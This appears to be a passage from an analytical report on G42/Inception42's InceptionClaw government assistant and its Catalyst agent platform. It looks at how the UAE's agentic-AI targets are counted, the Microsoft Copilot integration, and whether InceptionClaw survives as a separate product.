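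The department calls its approach "domain rewiring", which means asking how officials would organise a whole area of work if they designed it today with AI. An executive assistant has the more modest purpose of helping an official keep up with existing meetings and email. Both sides said they wanted to add more products later, so InceptionClaw could still become part of the agreement. In July, however, the department chose Microsoft's Copilot as the standard assistant for its civil servants.

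### What do the targets count?

Early in 2026, G42 set an even larger target, saying it would create and deploy one billion AI agents by the end of the year, as Ibrahim reported. Inception's product sheet describes InceptionClaw as a foundation for them. At a summit in Dubai in February, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, spoke of agents that could act for their users even while the users slept, according to The National (2026). Inception promises something close to this with InceptionClaw. It is unclear what would count toward G42's target or the two government targets.

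| Target | Deadline | What counts | Public progress figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of federal government on AI agents | April 2028, if the two years began with the announcement | "Sectors, services, and operations", with no published counting method | Four agents in May 2026, but apparently no percentage |
| "AI-native" Abu Dhabi government | 2027 | No precise definition, though the department counts use cases | More than 100 use cases in February 2026 |
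| One billion G42 agents | End of 2026 | Agents created and deployed, with no clear definition of one agent | None in the launch release or in reports on the July agreement with Microsoft |

The same federal percentage could represent very different amounts of work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ministry offers 100 services and that five of them account for 80% of requests. If agents handled only those five, they would cover 5% of the services but 80% of the requests. The ministry could instead reach the 50% target by using agents for 50 rarely used services, and most people would notice no difference.

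The wording of the target has also changed since April, when the Cabinet spoke of sectors, services and operations. By August the target covered "operations, services, and tasks", according to ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026), a report on a workshop for more than 100 federal officials. Tasks are much smaller than sectors, so a ministry could hand over half of its tasks without fully handing over any service.

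In April, Sheikh Mohammed described AI that could carry out a series of actions "without human intervention". But InceptionClaw requires a person to approve important actions, so it isn't clear whether a minister's office that used it would count as transformed.

Some of the strategy's other goals are easier to check. The government plans to train 80,000 federal employees, and Ata reports in *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI* that nine companies will help. The government also wants to cut the time its operations take by at least half. A third goal, to improve the quality and accuracy of its output by 90%, needs a definition. If 95% of a ministry's decisions are already correct, it can't make 90% more of them correct, but it could try to remove 90% of the errors.

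Abu Dhabi has published the most useful numbers. In February, its Department of Government Enablement had a pipeline of more than 200 AI use cases for government bodies, with more than 100 in use. It expected about 25 use cases from Inception's purchasing software and at least 10 from its staffing software, which would be roughly a sixth of the pipeline if they are part of it. In a separate announcement with Microsoft, the department set a target of more than 1,000 agents across the public sector. These numbers don't measure how much work the software does, since a use case could be a tool that an entire department relies on or one that a few people rarely use.

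The target of a billion agents works out to about 90 for each of the UAE's roughly 11 million residents. It is also 20 times the 50 million agents that Microsoft's customers worldwide have registered in its supervision system. Inception's Chandan Rajah told Ibrahim that G42 was "hiring agents to be part of the workforce", which suggests one agent for each job. If agents are counted that way, the target looks far out of reach.

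A looser count would make a billion agents fairly easy to reach. OpenClaw checks a user's accounts 48 times a day by default. If G42 counted every check as a new agent, 100,000 users would produce a billion in about seven months. The total would then be a poor measure of how much useful work the agents had done. G42 would have to publish its definition along with any total it announces at the end of December.

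### From an assistant to a platform

After the launch, the company's publicity moved from the assistant to Catalyst, the platform it runs on. On 6 July the company, by then called Inception42, announced that agents built in Catalyst would work inside Microsoft 365 Copilot, and that agents built in Copilot would work in Catalyst.

If a ministry built a Catalyst agent to compare supplier contracts, an official could ask for a comparison in Outlook. Copilot would pass the request to the agent, which would use a model from Core42's Compass service, and the answer would appear in Outlook. In the interview *Inception42, Microsoft partner to scale agentic AI from pilots to UAE operations* (Zaman, 2026), Koshy said people would get a wider choice of agents without having to learn a new system.

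The arrangement makes commercial sense for both companies. Tens of thousands of Abu Dhabi's civil servants have Copilot licences, so Inception42 can reach them without persuading them to open another program, and Microsoft gets agents made for local government work. But in May G42 had promoted InceptionClaw as an alternative to general-purpose assistants that regulated organisations couldn't trust, and two months later Inception42 was offering its agents through Copilot, one of those assistants.

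The companies promise that the data will stay in the country, and Microsoft is sending engineers to help customers. The technology site tbreak noted that the companies had not announced availability dates or licensing requirements, or named any early customers.

That month, Koshy also told the business publication AGBI that Inception42 would start deploying agents across the federal government in the third quarter of 2026. He said the countdown had begun and people were following it on their dashboards, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Inception42 Sets Q3 Launch for Ambitious UAE Government AI Overhaul*. Government bodies would build and manage their agents in Catalyst, and employees would use them through programs such as Copilot. Circuit's *Abu Dhabi’s Inception42 installs AI agents across UAE government* adds that some agencies were beginning to use the system.

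It is unclear how far this rollout has gone. The third quarter ended in September, but the Cabinet did not approve the federal strategy and FedAI until November. Inception42 may have started with a few ministries while the government was still preparing the common platform. There seems to be no public list of federal bodies that use Catalyst.

Supervisors can watch their agents and track failure rates in Catalyst's command centre. Koshy also argued that because a person always reviews and directs the agents, that person is accountable for their mistakes. This position is convenient for a supplier, and it leaves out the supplier's responsibility for what the approval screen shows. Koshy was more realistic about the errors themselves, and said that nobody should expect a rollout without mistakes.

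In October, Inception42 signed a memorandum of understanding with Solutions+, its partner since May. The May agreement covered Inception's "AI products and services". The October memorandum pairs Solutions+ with G42's platform for AI agents and aims for large-scale use in the UAE, according to Disrupts' *Solutions+ and Inception42 partner to scale agentic AI in the UAE*. The change in wording is consistent with the move towards Catalyst, although a memorandum doesn't commit any customer to buying it.

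OpenAI, which makes InceptionClaw's language models, has begun a separate project with Abu Dhabi's government. In November they launched a system that turns government policy into rules that software can apply, according to The Datatech Times' *OpenAI and Abu Dhabi launch machine-readable government platform* (2026). For example, a policy requiring three quotations for purchases above a certain sum could become a check that runs before anyone places an order. The processing takes place on chips inside the UAE. It isn't clear whether G42 is involved.

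An assistant like InceptionClaw could check its proposed actions against such rules before a person sees them. But the project shows that Abu Dhabi can work with OpenAI on government software that isn't an Inception product. Inception42 has its own five-year partnership with OpenAI, so the two companies are both partners and possible competitors.

G42 may also have a second assistant for officials. In February, three months before the launch, Albergotti (2026) reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that OpenAI and G42 were working on a version of ChatGPT for the UAE government, which they would adapt to the local language, political outlook and restrictions on speech. If InceptionClaw ever used such a model, a buyer would want to test whether the speech restrictions led it to omit information from its briefings.

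### Is InceptionClaw still a separate product?

The evidence that InceptionClaw is still a separate product comes mostly from May. It had its own name, product sheet and page on Inception's website, and the page was still up on 22 May. Neither Inception nor G42 seems to have announced its withdrawal. InceptionClaw also does something the Copilot link doesn't obviously replace. In Koshy's example for Zaman, an agent handles a request inside Outlook or Teams, so the user still has to ask, whereas InceptionClaw is meant to work unprompted.

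The company's public statements since the launch suggest that Catalyst may have absorbed InceptionClaw. Zaman's report on the Microsoft agreement and the accounts of Koshy's AGBI interview describe Catalyst at some length but don't mention InceptionClaw. Both were good opportunities to promote an assistant for government officials, especially one that already worked with Outlook and Teams. Koshy told Zaman that the company was concentrating on the investment and energy sectors and that it now shipped products in three weeks instead of a year. The company has not announced a new version of InceptionClaw in the roughly 30 weeks since the launch.

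G42's *Inception* lists (In)Alpha, (In)Climate, (In)Health and (In)Energy as key products. The list helps little here because these products are for particular fields, and a general assistant wouldn't belong among them.

The two readings are closer than they look, because InceptionClaw ran on Catalyst from the start. Inception42 could offer the same assistant as one of many Catalyst agents, still delivering briefings in Teams, and users might notice only the missing name. Most likely, the assistant survives inside G42 or as a set of functions in Catalyst, while the company concentrates on selling the platform. This inference is based on seven months of publicity, and a single new customer announcement could overturn it.

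The difference would matter to an organisation that applied for early access in May. A contract for InceptionClaw should require Inception42 to maintain the monitoring, briefings and approval queue. A contract for Catalyst might provide only the tools to build them, and the customer would need its own staff to decide what the assistant monitors and when it interrupts.
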